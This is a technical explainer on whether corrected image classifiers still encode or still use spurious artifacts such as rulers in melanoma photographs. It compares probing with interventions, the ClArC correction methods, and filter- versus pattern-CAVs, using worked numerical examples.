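# Whether a corrected network still encodes an artifact or still uses it

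## Encoding an artifact and using it

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and its decisions can come to depend on anything in those examples that helps predict the label, including things that should not affect the decision. If dermatologists mostly place rulers beside the moles that worry them, rulers will be correlated with melanoma in their photographs, and a network trained on those photographs can score well by responding to the ruler. Engineers have several ways to correct such a network. Judging the correction is harder because it requires checking both whether the ruler still shows up in the network's internal activations and whether it still changes the diagnosis, and the two results often differ.

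### Artifacts and core features

The ruler is an *artifact*, an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for the prediction. A *core feature* is a valid reason, such as the irregular border of the lesion. Many writers call artifacts spurious features or shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) reserve "shortcut" for a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learns position instead of shape. Test images with the same arrangement can't reveal this, since position and shape give the same answer on them. When the positions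 change, the network does no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", because somebody has to decide that shape is a valid reason and position is not, and no measurement on the network will settle that.

In a study whose abstract appears in Physician's Weekly, Julia Winkler and colleagues superimposed scale bars on close-up photographs of skin lesions and tested a diagnostic network on the results. The network still detected between 87% and 95.7% of melanomas. But four of the bars reduced its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, to between zero and 43.9%.

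Chest X-rays are the other standard example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

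Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either site. This shows that the hospital can be identified from the image, but not that the pneumonia network uses that information. A second experiment gives more direct evidence. They drew new training sets from the same two hospitals and set the pneumonia rates themselves. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The hospital was presumably just as easy to recognise in every training set, but recognising it helped predict pneumonia only when the rates differed.

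### Reading the activations

We can study what a network encodes separately from what it does by splitting it at some layer. The part before the split turns an image x into a list of numbers a(x), the *representation*. The part after it, the *head*, turns a(x) into a prediction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) split networks this way to study skin images from ISIC2019, a collection that contains real band-aids, rulers and skin-marker ink. They note that the best layer to split at depends on the feature, since networks detect colours and edges in early layers and something like a band-aid closer to the output.

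A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict, from the representation alone and without using the network's head, whether a given feature is in the input. To build one for rulers, a researcher runs photographs with and without rulers through the network and fits the probe to the resulting vectors a(x). A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Its AUC is the probability that this sum is higher for a random photograph with a ruler than for a random one without.

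The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is closely related to the linear probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as a direction in the representation that points from inputs without a concept towards inputs with it. They took the direction from the weights of a linear classifier, which makes it a *filter-CAV*. The *pattern-CAV* of Pahde and colleagues is based on how the activations vary with the concept label, and for two groups it is the difference between their mean activations. The two kinds of CAV can point in rather different directions, because a classifier's weights also adjust for activity unrelated to the concept.

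### Encoding, decodability and use

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), a study of a benchmark for drone videos, gives definitions that apply directly to an artifact such as a ruler in an image. A representation *encodes* the ruler if the mutual information between the two is above zero. A family of probes *decodes* the ruler if some probe in the family predicts it with less than a stated error, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it names the probes. A network *uses* the ruler if adding a ruler to the image or removing it changes the distribution of the network's outputs.

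The last definition requires an intervention. Comparing outputs for photographs that happen to have rulers with outputs for photographs that don't would answer a different question, as the arithmetic below shows, although it would be easier.

Suppose the label y is +1 for melanoma and −1 for a harmless lesion, and t is 1 if there is a ruler in the photograph and 0 if there is none. The representation has two coordinates:

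a1 = y + noise

a2 = 4t + noise

Each noise term is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Coordinate a1 carries the core feature and a2 carries the artifact. Before the correction the head computes

logit = a1 + a2 − 2

The logit is the number that the network converts into a probability of melanoma, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The network classifies a lesion as melanoma when the logit is above zero. If a ruler is placed beside a lesion and nothing else changes, t goes from 0 to 1, and a2 and the logit both rise by 4. For a typical harmless lesion, with a1 = −1, the logit rises from −1 + 0 − 2 = −3 to −1 + 4 − 2 = +1, and the probability of melanoma rises from 5% to 73%.

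After the correction the head computes

logit = 2·a1

The ruler still raises a2 by 4, but a2 now has a weight of 0, so the ruler changes the logit by 0 × 4 = 0. When both labels are equally common, the log-odds of melanoma given a1 are [(a1 + 1)² − (a1 − 1)²]/2 = 2·a1, so this head, which multiplies a1 by 2, uses the core feature as well as any head could.

The correction also changes accuracy. The uncorrected network is right about 98% of the time when ruler and label agree (melanoma with a ruler, harmless lesion without) and about 24% of the time when they conflict. The corrected network is right 84% of the time in all four groups, so accuracy in the worst group rises from about 24% to 84%. But the uncorrected network has the better average accuracy on test photographs where ruler and label agree more than about 81% of the time.

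A probe can detect the ruler from a2 alone. The a2 value of a photograph with a ruler minus that of one without has mean 4 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The probe's AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero. That probability is the share of a normal distribution below 4/1.41 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.998. The correction changed the head but left a1 and a2 as they were, so the AUC is the same before and after.

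The same example shows why the definition of use needs an intervention. Suppose that in the original photographs every melanoma has a ruler and no harmless lesion does. The corrected logit, 2·a1, then averages +2 on the photographs with rulers and −2 on those without. This gap of 4 comes from the lesions, because the corrected network does not respond to the ruler, but it equals the amount by which the ruler moved the uncorrected logit.

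### Four combinations

A network may or may not encode an artifact, and may or may not use it. The example can show every combination that matters in practice. The figures below assume that rulers are equally common in test photographs of harmless lesions and of melanomas. Otherwise a1, which tracks the label, would also track the ruler.

| Case | Representation | Logit | AUC of a linear probe for the ruler | Shift in the logit when a ruler appears |
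|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | a1, a2 | a1 + a2 − 2 | 0.998 | 4 |
| Encoded, not used | a1, a2 | 2·a1 | 0.998 | 0 |
| Neither encoded nor used | a1 only | 2·a1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Used, missed by a linear probe | a1, two-sided a2 | a1 + \|a2\| − 2 | 0.5 | about 3.2 |

The corrected network in the second row shows a pattern that also occurs outside toy examples. Neuroscientists have long known that information about an object's category can be read from much of a person's visual system, but that only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) applies this finding to artificial networks. For language models, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues argued in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that a successful probe is no evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

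Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer they trained to count black shapes. It cuts the image into patches and carries a vector, called a token, for each patch from layer to layer, along with one extra token, CLS, which it uses to produce its final answer. Huang and Chang probed individual tokens for the count. They also copied a token's activations from the run on one image into the run on another, to see whether the predicted count followed. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token at that depth did not change the prediction. In the final layers, probe accuracy on the tokens of the shapes themselves also passed 90%, and copying those tokens did not change the prediction either.

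Strictly speaking, the case in the fourth row of the table cannot occur. If the whole computation runs through the chosen layer, the head receives only a(x). If a(x) has the same distribution with and without a ruler, the output does too, so the head cannot be using the ruler. A linear probe can, however, fail to detect information about the ruler that the head uses.

Suppose, for example, that a2 responds to contrast, so that a white ruler raises it by 4 and a black ruler lowers it by 4. Compared with a photograph without a ruler, one with a white ruler has the higher a2 with probability 0.998, and one with a black ruler with probability 0.002. If the two kinds are equally common, a2 has an AUC of 0.5, and no weighted sum of a1 and a2 does better. But a head with one hidden layer can compute the absolute value |a2|, which averages 4 with a ruler and 0.8 without, so the ruler moves the logit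 by about 3.2. A probe that could also take absolute values would reach an AUC of 0.995.

Su and Zhang prove the general point with a representation that keeps only the square of a normally distributed quantity M with mean zero. Squaring removes the sign, so the best estimate of M from M² is always zero. That estimate has the same squared error as one made without any data, even though M² carries information about M. This is less of a problem for a yes-or-no artifact. If the activations follow different distributions with and without the ruler, a flexible enough probe with enough data will rank a photograph with a ruler above one without a ruler more often than not. If a probe misses a yes-or-no artifact that is in the representation, the probe is not flexible enough or the sample is too small.

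Elazar and colleagues therefore went too far in writing that if a probe scores at chance, the model cannot be using the information. Their claim nearly holds when the head is a single linear layer. If the ruler raises the average logit of such a head, the head's own weights form a linear probe that separates the two groups on average. With more layers between the representation and the output, the claim fails, as it does for the ruler with |a2|. *Use and usability* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that later processing is linear, which researchers make when they take a linear decoder as a stand-in for what the next layer can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists "not encoded, because probe accuracy is low" among the conclusions that probing cannot support.

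The same thing happens in the counting network, which is a trained model. In its middle layers, linear probes recovered little about the count from the tokens of the shapes, but copying one of those tokens from an image with two shapes into the run on an image with one shape changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention layers gather weak traces of the count from these tokens, though they call this explanation preliminary. The evidence comes from one network on synthetic images, and each probe used a single token, so the count may have been easy to read from several tokens together.

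A small sample can also hide an artifact. Su and Zhang calculated that, with their few independent groups of drone videos, a probe could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more. They observed 0.08. This result rules out a strong linear signal but provides almost no evidence about a moderate one. A hospital with forty ruler photographs to test on may have a similar problem.

### Which quantity should decide

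After a correction, *residual decodability* is how well a probe can still detect the artifact, and *residual use* is how much the artifact still changes the output. In the two-coordinate example, the corrected network fails on residual decodability but passes on residual use. The probe's AUC stays at 0.998 as long as a2 remains in the representation, however much the head improves. The effect of the ruler on the output, however, falls from 4 to 0.

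For the patients whose photographs this network will classify, use matters more than encoding, because a ruler that doesn't change the logits doesn't change the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues lean the same way, accepting probes for auditing what sensitive information a model holds but not for judging whether it is safe. Decodability still matters for later versions of the network, because coordinate a2 is still there, and anyone who fits a new head to the same representation on data where rulers again go with melanoma can give it weight again. Measurements of residual use also depend on the images chosen and on how the artifact is added or removed, and a clumsy intervention can return zero even when the network still uses the artifact. Which quantity is better for judging a correction depends on how far each measurement can be trusted on a real network, and on how often an unused artifact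 comes back into use.

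## What each correction method changes inside a network

A correction can only change the weights it retrains, the activations it edits, and whatever the network computes from them. Measurements taken anywhere else in the network will stay the same. The first step in judging a correction is therefore to list what it could have changed. For some methods, this list is enough to determine whether the artifact is still decodable, without fitting a probe.

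The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods, developed at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the Technical University of Berlin, all represent the artifact as a CAV but differ in what they do with it. Fraunhofer HHI's overview page, *Class Artifact Compensation*, lists four versions. P-ClArC and R-ClArC edit activations while the network is running, and A-ClArC and RR-ClArC fine-tune the layers after the CAV.

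In the formulas below, v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and v·a is the weighted sum that measures how far a representation a extends in the direction of v. In the ruler example, v = (0, 1), so v·a = a2.

### P-ClArC: fixing the activation along the CAV

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts one extra step after the chosen layer and leaves all the weights alone. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, defined the step as

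a′ = a − [v·(a − z)] v

where z is the average representation of images without the artifact. Whatever value an image had along v, it now has the value v·z. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

In the ruler example, a2 averages 0 in photographs without a ruler, so the step sets a2 to 0 for every photograph and the ruler's effect on the logit falls from 4 to 0. But the head still computes a1 + a2 − 2, which now equals a1 − 2. The −2 had offset the ruler's contribution, which is now gone, so the corrected network recognises only 16% of melanomas, with or without a ruler. Worst-group accuracy falls from 24% to 16%, even though residual use is zero.

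This shift disappears if z is the average over an equal mix of photographs with and without rulers. The step then sets a2 to 2, the logit becomes a1, and accuracy is 84% in every group. Anders and colleagues found the same shift in their own two-class toy example. They suggest averaging over all images of the class that contains the artifact, although this changes the outputs for artifact-free images.

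When the head is a single linear layer with weights w and constant b, the same correction can be written as a change to the head:

w′ = w − (w·v) v

b′ = b + (w·v)(v·z)

For the ruler, the weights change from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and the constant from −2 to −2 + v·z. An engineer could therefore make this correction by inserting the step or by rewriting the weights, and the predictions would be identical on every photograph. But a probe for the ruler just before the head would have an AUC of 0.998 if the engineer rewrote the weights and 0.5 if the engineer inserted the step. A probe result for P-ClArC therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the probe was before or after the step.

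The step also means we can't test whether the network uses the artifact by moving the activations along v just before the step to imitate it. Adding any multiple of v to a gives the same a′, so the output won't change, whether or not v has anything to do with rulers. Anders and colleagues concede this about their own evaluation, which added the CAV to the activations. As a separate check, they looked at heatmaps of the pixels that drove each prediction.

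On a real network, v never matches the artifact exactly. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) rendered pairs of images of artificial birds that differed only in whether a green box was present, and compared the CAV with the change in activations that the box caused. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the cosine between the two averaged 0.82 for a pattern-CAV and 0.10 for a filter-CAV. The projection removes only the part of the change that lies along v, leaving √(1 − cosine²) of the original length, which is 57% for a cosine of 0.82 and more than 99% for a cosine of 0.10. Some of this remainder comes from the box hiding part of the bird. But if the head responds to the remainder, the box still changes the output.

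### R-ClArC: projecting only some images

P-ClArC assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to v, so that images without the artifact hardly vary along it. Bareeva and colleagues found that they vary considerably. In skin images from ISIC2019, the CAV for bright reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. For the bird images, the researchers had added the green box to a third of one species' training images and relabelled those images as the other species. The resulting CAV pointed partly towards the ordinary features of that other species.

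Projection then lowers accuracy on images that never contained the artifact. The ResNet-18's accuracy on clean bird images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. On clean ISIC2019 images, suppressing three artifacts lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0% and an EfficientNet-B0's from 85.3% to 51.5%.

Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) applies the same projection, but only to images that meet a condition:

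a′ = a − [v·(a − z)] v if the condition holds

a′ = a otherwise

Bareeva and colleagues tested applying the correction only when the predicted class is one the artifact is known to favour, only when the artifact is present, and only when both conditions hold. With the combined condition, accuracy on clean ISIC2019 images returned to 83.0% for the ResNet-18 and 84.4% for the EfficientNet-B0. On the birds, the class condition did not help the ResNet-18, because P-ClArC had lowered accuracy on clean images of the species associated with the box, and the class condition still applies the correction to those images. The artifact condition restored accuracy to 97.6%.

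Bareeva and colleagues detected the artifact with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the same layer that they edited. The probe was right between 91.8% and 100% of the time on held-out ISIC2019 images. This version of R-ClArC works only as long as the artifact remains easy to decode at that layer, so a rule that fails any correction with high decodability there would fail this one even when it works.

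If the detector misses the artifact, the correction isn't applied. Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test photograph and tested a VGG-16 network. It classified 20.1% of the images correctly without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC, and 27.6% with R-ClArC under the artifact condition. They attribute the gap between the two methods to conditions that fail to trigger the correction when it is needed.

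In the ruler example, with a perfect detector and z at the artifact-free average, the correction sets a2 to exactly 0 for every photograph with a ruler, while the others keep values scattered around 0. A linear probe after this step has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe that uses the absolute value |a2| can separate the two groups perfectly, which it could not do before the correction.

### A-ClArC: adding the artifact during fine-tuning

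Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the P-ClArC formula but sets z to the average representation of images *with* the artifact. During fine-tuning, an inserted step applies the formula to each image with probability p and leaves the label unchanged. Rulers then also appear with harmless lesions, so relying on them helps the head less. Only the layers after the CAV layer are trained, and the inserted step is not used afterward.

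A larger p narrows the gap in ruler frequency between melanomas and harmless lesions, but it leaves the head fewer training examples without rulers. If a share r1 of the melanomas and r0 of the harmless lesions have rulers, augmentation changes those shares to p + (1 − p)r1 and p + (1 − p)r0. The gap shrinks from r1 − r0 to (1 − p)(r1 − r0) and closes completely only at p = 1, when every representation carries the artifact and the head has no training examples without it.

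The ruler example shows what this does. With p = 1, a2 is always 4 during fine-tuning, and each step of gradient descent changes the weight on a2 by four times as much as it changes the constant. The weight starts at 1 and the constant at −2. Training settles when 4 × weight + constant = 0, which happens at a weight of 0.53 and a constant of −2.12. The corrected head is

logit = 2·a1 + 0.53·a2 − 2.12

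and a ruler still raises the logit by 2.1, about half as much as before. The fine-tuning loss is as low as it can go, so nothing in training signals that the correction is incomplete. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, name this as a weakness of A-ClArC, saying that its indirect regularization may unlearn a bias only in part.

Anders and colleagues used p = 0.5 for fine-tuning on activations, which leaves half of the gap between the classes. In their toy example, they added the artifact only to the class that lacked it. Doing this in the right proportion can close the gap while keeping images with and without the artifact in the training data.

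A-ClArC has also been run directly on images, by cutting out a watermark and pasting it onto training pictures of other classes. This trains the whole network, so the representation can change at every layer.

### RR-ClArC: penalising the response to the CAV

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) works on the head's sensitivity to the artifact directly. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tune with the loss

classification loss + λ·(∇f(a)·v)²

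where f is the head, and ∇f(a)·v is the rate at which its output changes as the representation moves along v. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ruler example this rate is just the weight on a2, so the penalty is λ times that weight squared, and a larger λ pushes the weight closer to zero. An overly strong penalty eventually lowers accuracy overall, and Dreyer and colleagues chose λ by trying values up to 10¹² on validation images.

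With several classes, each class output has its own rate, g1, g2 and so on. Dreyer and colleagues give each class a random sign for each image before summing the rates and squaring the result. The cross terms average out, leaving an average penalty of g1² + g2² + …. Without the random signs, a rate of +1 for melanoma would cancel a rate of −1 for a harmless mole. They can also penalise the rate for a single class, an option that P-ClArC and A-ClArC lack. For example, in an ImageNet classifier, a timestamp should not count as evidence of a tench (a fish), but similar features help the network recognise digital clocks.

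The penalty covers only very small movements along v, while a real ruler moves a2 by 4. A head with several layers could raise the logit by 3 as a2 passes 2 and be flat everywhere else. Its rate of change would be zero at a2 = 0 and a2 = 4, where most photographs lie, so the penalty would be close to zero even though a ruler would raise the logit by 3.

### What freezing decides in advance

RR-ClArC requires freezing every layer up to and including the CAV layer. Otherwise, fine-tuning could satisfy the penalty by moving the ruler's signal to another direction, and v would no longer match that signal.

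The representation a(x) depends only on the image and the weights up to that layer, so freezing those weights leaves a(x) unchanged for every photograph. A probe trained on a(x) after the correction will therefore have the same AUC as before, apart from randomness in fitting it. Because the AUC would be the same whether or not RR-ClArC worked, an unchanged AUC is not evidence that RR-ClArC failed, or of anything else about the correction.

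The argument applies to every method that changes only the head, including A-ClArC on activations, and to the layer before the inserted step in P-ClArC and R-ClArC. It no longer applies if the engineer later unfreezes the network and trains further, an option that Dreyer and colleagues mention. Batch normalisation can also change the activations while the weights are frozen, because many training programs keep updating the running averages it uses to rescale them. Running a few photographs through both networks and comparing the activations is enough to check for this, and it is quicker and more exact than training another probe.

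The activations of later layers can change. Their only input is a(x), so they can't contain information about the ruler that a(x) lacks, but they can make that information easier or harder to read. In the ruler example, the only later quantity is the logit. On test photographs where rulers are equally common for both labels, the AUC for detecting a ruler from the logit is 0.95 before correction and 0.5 after, when the logit is 2·a1.

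A correction can work without lowering the AUC in a later layer. Suppose the head computes a hidden layer u = Wa, where W is a weight matrix, and then a logit c·u. The logit's rate of change along the CAV direction v is c·(Wv). Fine-tuning can bring this to zero by shrinking Wv, which removes the CAV direction from the hidden layer. It can also make c orthogonal to Wv, in which case the hidden layer still encodes the ruler but the logit does not depend on it.

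Dreyer and colleagues take their CAVs at the last convolutional layer, so how much there is to probe after it depends on the network. VGG-16 has two hidden layers between that layer and the output, and both are worth probing. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 have little more than a pooling step and a single linear layer after it. For those two networks, RR-ClArC is close to last-layer retraining with an extra penalty, and decodability could have changed only at the outputs.

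### What to expect from each method

Other kinds of correction fit the same scheme. Last-layer retraining fits a new final linear layer to a fixed representation, so the freezing argument applies to it in full. Erasure edits the representation as P-ClArC does, but with an edit chosen so that a linear probe can no longer detect the artifact.

Full retraining on balanced data can change every weight. Balancing removes the reason to use the artifact but leaves the artifact in the images, and nothing in the loss rewards the network for ignoring it in early layers. Use should therefore fall, but the artifact may or may not remain decodable. Anders and colleagues tried a lighter version, fine-tuning on coloured handwritten digits. Their original networks were trained with colour on 20% of the images of one digit only, and some scored as low as 10% when every test image was coloured. After fine-tuning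 with colour on 20% of the images of every digit, they scored close to their usual 99%. These scores reflect how much the networks used the colour, so the networks may still have encoded it.

In the table, "up to the edited layer" means the edited layer's activations and everything before them. "Beyond it" means whatever the network computes from those activations, including any inserted step.

| Method | What changes | Decodability up to the edited layer | Decodability beyond it | Use |
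|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | No weights; activations along the CAV, for every image | Same as before | None along the CAV, but other directions may still carry the artifact | Falls as far as the CAV matches the artifact's real effect; core features that overlap with the CAV suffer too |
| R-ClArC | No weights; activations along the CAV, for images that meet the condition | Same as before; must stay high if a probe detects the artifact | Lower for linear probes; nonlinear probes may detect the edit itself | Falls where the condition holds, unchanged elsewhere |
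| A-ClArC on activations | Weights after the CAV layer | Same as before | Can rise or fall | Falls, possibly only in part |
| RR-ClArC | Weights after the CAV layer | Same as before | Can rise or fall | Response to small movements along the CAV falls towards zero; larger movements may still have an effect |
| Last-layer retraining | Weights of the final linear layer | Same as before | Only the outputs can change | Falls if artifact and label are uncorrelated in the new data |
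| Erasure | Activations at one layer | Same as before | Chance level for a linear probe at the edit; nonlinear probes may still succeed | Falls for a linear head; a nonlinear head may still use what remains |
| Full retraining on balanced data | All weights | Can rise or fall at any layer | Can rise or fall at any layer | Falls, because the artifact no longer helps predict the label |

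## Fitting a new probe to the corrected network

Measuring residual decodability in the layers that a correction could have changed requires a newly fitted probe, a balanced set of images, and comparisons for interpreting the probe's AUC.

### The procedure

The engineer first collects images with and without the artifact. The archive will contain some photographs with rulers, and the engineer can add rulers to others. Pahde and colleagues cut real artifacts out of skin photographs and pasted them onto clean ones, and they printed timestamps onto other images. A photograph and its pasted copy differ only in the pasted patch, so the probe can't rely on other differences between them. But it may learn to detect the patch's edges, so it is worth also testing the probe on photographs taken with rulers in them.

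The next step is to balance the images by class. Melanomas must be equally common in photographs with and without rulers, or a probe that recognises melanomas will appear to detect rulers. Adding a ruler to every clean photograph balances the classes, but balancing archive photographs usually means discarding some. When Bareeva and colleagues trained their artifact detectors, they limited the ratio between images with and without the artifact. This keeps one group from far outnumbering the other, but it does not give both groups the same mix of classes.

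The engineer then splits the images into a training set and a test set. All photographs of one patient must go into the same set, since a probe that recognises the patient could otherwise score well without detecting the ruler.

Probing should cover every layer that the correction could have changed, plus one that it could not. The unchanged layer should give the same AUC for both networks, and a difference probably means there is a mistake in the code. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak. The peak is biased upwards because it is the largest of several noisy numbers. With 40 test images in each group and 13 layers that contain no information about the ruler, the highest AUC would average about 0.61 if the layers were independent.

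At each layer, the engineer fits a new CAV to the corrected network, because fine-tuning may have moved the ruler's signal to a different direction. The old CAV could then have an AUC of 0.5 even though the ruler was still as easy to decode as before. Both networks should get a new CAV, fitted with the same images and settings, so that any difference in AUC comes from the networks.

The result to report is the AUC on the test images, with an interval. For a probe at chance, the AUC on n1 images with the artifact and n0 without has a standard deviation of

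√((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12·n1·n0))

With 40 images in each group, the standard deviation of the AUC expected by chance is 0.065, so chance alone can produce AUCs between about 0.37 and 0.63. With 400 in each group, the range is 0.46 to 0.54. If only 40 photographs have rulers, the standard deviation is still 0.046 even with an unlimited supply of photographs without them.

The formula applies only at chance. For higher AUCs, the engineer can resample the test patients with replacement about a thousand times and recompute the AUC each time, which gives an interval for the AUC. Computing both networks' AUCs on each draw also gives an interval for their difference, which is usually the number of interest. Neither interval accounts for the randomness in fitting the probe, so Barez and colleagues also ask for results across several random seeds and data splits.

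### What to compare the result with

An AUC of 0.9 after a correction means little without comparisons. The most important is the comparison with the uncorrected network, which shows whether the correction changed anything.

A second comparison is with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. A probe may detect the ruler there too, because a bright ruler changes the responses of random filters. If probes score 0.88 on the untrained network and 0.90 on the corrected one, almost all of the decodability comes from the ruler being visible in the image. Many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and probing that network shows how decodable the ruler was before training on skin photographs.

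For the third comparison, the engineer assigns the labels "ruler" and "no ruler" to the images at random and fits the probe again. Barez and colleagues describe this as a control task, and call the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure decodability by selectivity in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, with three seeds for each layer of a language model. They give each distinct word one random label. The same word can occur in the training and test texts, so a probe can memorise its label and score above chance on the test text.

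Photographs do not recur in this way, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUC of about 0.5 on the test images. The control therefore tests the procedure. If the engineer gives each patient one random label and the AUC is still clearly above 0.5, photographs of the same patient are probably in both the training and test sets. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times also gives the range of AUCs that chance produces, without relying on the formula.

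### Filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs

Let A be a table with one row of activations for each image, and let t be a column with +1 for images with the artifact and −1 for images without it. A filter-CAV is the vector h that best predicts the labels from the activations. In the version that uses ridge regression, h and a constant b minimise

‖t − Ah − b‖² + λ‖h‖²

where λ controls a penalty on large weights. A pattern-CAV does the reverse and predicts the activations from the labels. It minimises

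‖A − t·hᵀ − bᵀ‖²

where b now holds one constant for each coordinate, and the solution is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

With labels of +1 and −1, this is half the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Only the direction of a CAV matters, so the factor of one half can be ignored.

Without the penalty, the filter-CAV points along Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0), where μ1 and μ0 are the group means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. The pattern-CAV points along μ1 − μ0. The two directions agree if, for example, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but this is rarely true of real activations. Pahde and colleagues give a two-coordinate example in which only one coordinate carries the concept. When they multiply that coordinate by 1,000, the filter's weight on it shrinks in proportion and the filter points away from the concept, while the pattern-CAV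 still points in the right direction. Rescaling the activations before fitting improves the filters, but they note that researchers commonly skip this step.

They also compared pattern-CAVs and filter-CAVs in a VGG-16 network, at each of its 13 convolutional layers and on three datasets with artificial concepts. They computed the true concept direction by taking pairs of images with and without the concept and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The pattern-CAV was closer to this direction at every layer on all three datasets. The filter-CAV, taken from a linear support vector machine, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

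A filter-CAV is therefore better for detecting the artifact, and residual decodability should be measured as the AUC of a filter. A pattern-CAV is better for interventions such as projecting the artifact out, penalising the response to it, or moving activations along its direction. Pahde and colleagues tested this by correcting networks with RR-ClArC and each kind of CAV. On skin photographs that all carried a timestamp, the uncorrected VGG-16 had an accuracy of 28%. Correction raised it to between 30% and 37% with four kinds of filter-CAV, and to 69% with the pattern-CAV.

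The advantage was smaller in other networks. A ResNet-50 reached 71% with the pattern-CAV and 69% with the best filter, and a vision transformer reached 73% and 72%. For real band-aids, the choice made little difference, probably because band-aids had little effect on most of these networks to begin with.

### Projecting out the wrong direction

A small example shows why the two directions have different uses. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and the artifact shifts its mean by (2, 0). In both groups, each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between the two coordinates is 0.8.

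The filter-CAV is Σ⁻¹(2, 0), which points along (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same distribution with and without the artifact, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise. The filter's score, a1 − 0.8·a2, has variance 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and standard deviation 0.6. The artifact shifts the score by 2, which is 3.33 standard deviations. For normal distributions with equal variances, the AUC is the share of a standard normal distribution below 3.33/√2, or 0.991, and no linear probe can do better. The pattern-CAV points along (1, 0) and ignores the second coordinate, so its AUC is 0.921.

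If an engineer projects out the filter direction, as P-ClArC would with a filter-CAV, only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, 1), remains. The score along that direction is 0.8·a1 + a2, and the artifact shifts it by 1.6. The score's variance is 0.64 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92, so its standard deviation is 1.71 and the shift is 0.94 standard deviations. A new linear probe then has an AUC of 0.75.

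If the engineer projects out the difference between the means instead, only a2 remains. Its distribution is the same for both groups, so no probe of any kind can do better than 0.5.

| Direction projected out | What remains | Shift, in standard deviations | AUC of the CAV that was projected out | AUC of the best new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both coordinates | 3.33 | – | 0.991 |
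| Filter-CAV, (1, −0.8) | 0.8·a1 + a2 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Pattern-CAV, (1, 0) | a2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth column shows another reason to fit a new CAV. Projection gives every image the same value along the filter-CAV, so that CAV's AUC is 0.5 whether or not the artifact is still decodable. An engineer who reused it would conclude that the correction had removed the artifact completely, but a new probe would still detect it in three pairs out of four.

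### The equal-means theorem

Projecting out the mean difference works here because it makes the mean activations of the two groups equal. *LEACE* (2023) uses the term *linear guardedness* for a representation from which no linear probe can predict a label with a lower expected loss than a constant can, for any loss function that is convex in the probe's output, such as the logistic loss. A representation has this property exactly when the two groups have equal mean activations.

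Suppose the two groups have the same mean activations. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its average, c, is also the same in both groups. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with c therefore cannot increase the loss, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant probe.

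If the means differ instead, the gradient of the expected logistic loss with respect to the probe's weights, evaluated at the best constant probe, is −p(1 − p)(μ1 − μ0), where p is the share of images with the artifact. This is not zero, so a small step along the difference in means gives a lower loss than the constant probe.

Projecting out the pattern-CAV removes the whole difference between the means, whatever the covariances are, while projecting out a filter-CAV generally leaves some of it.

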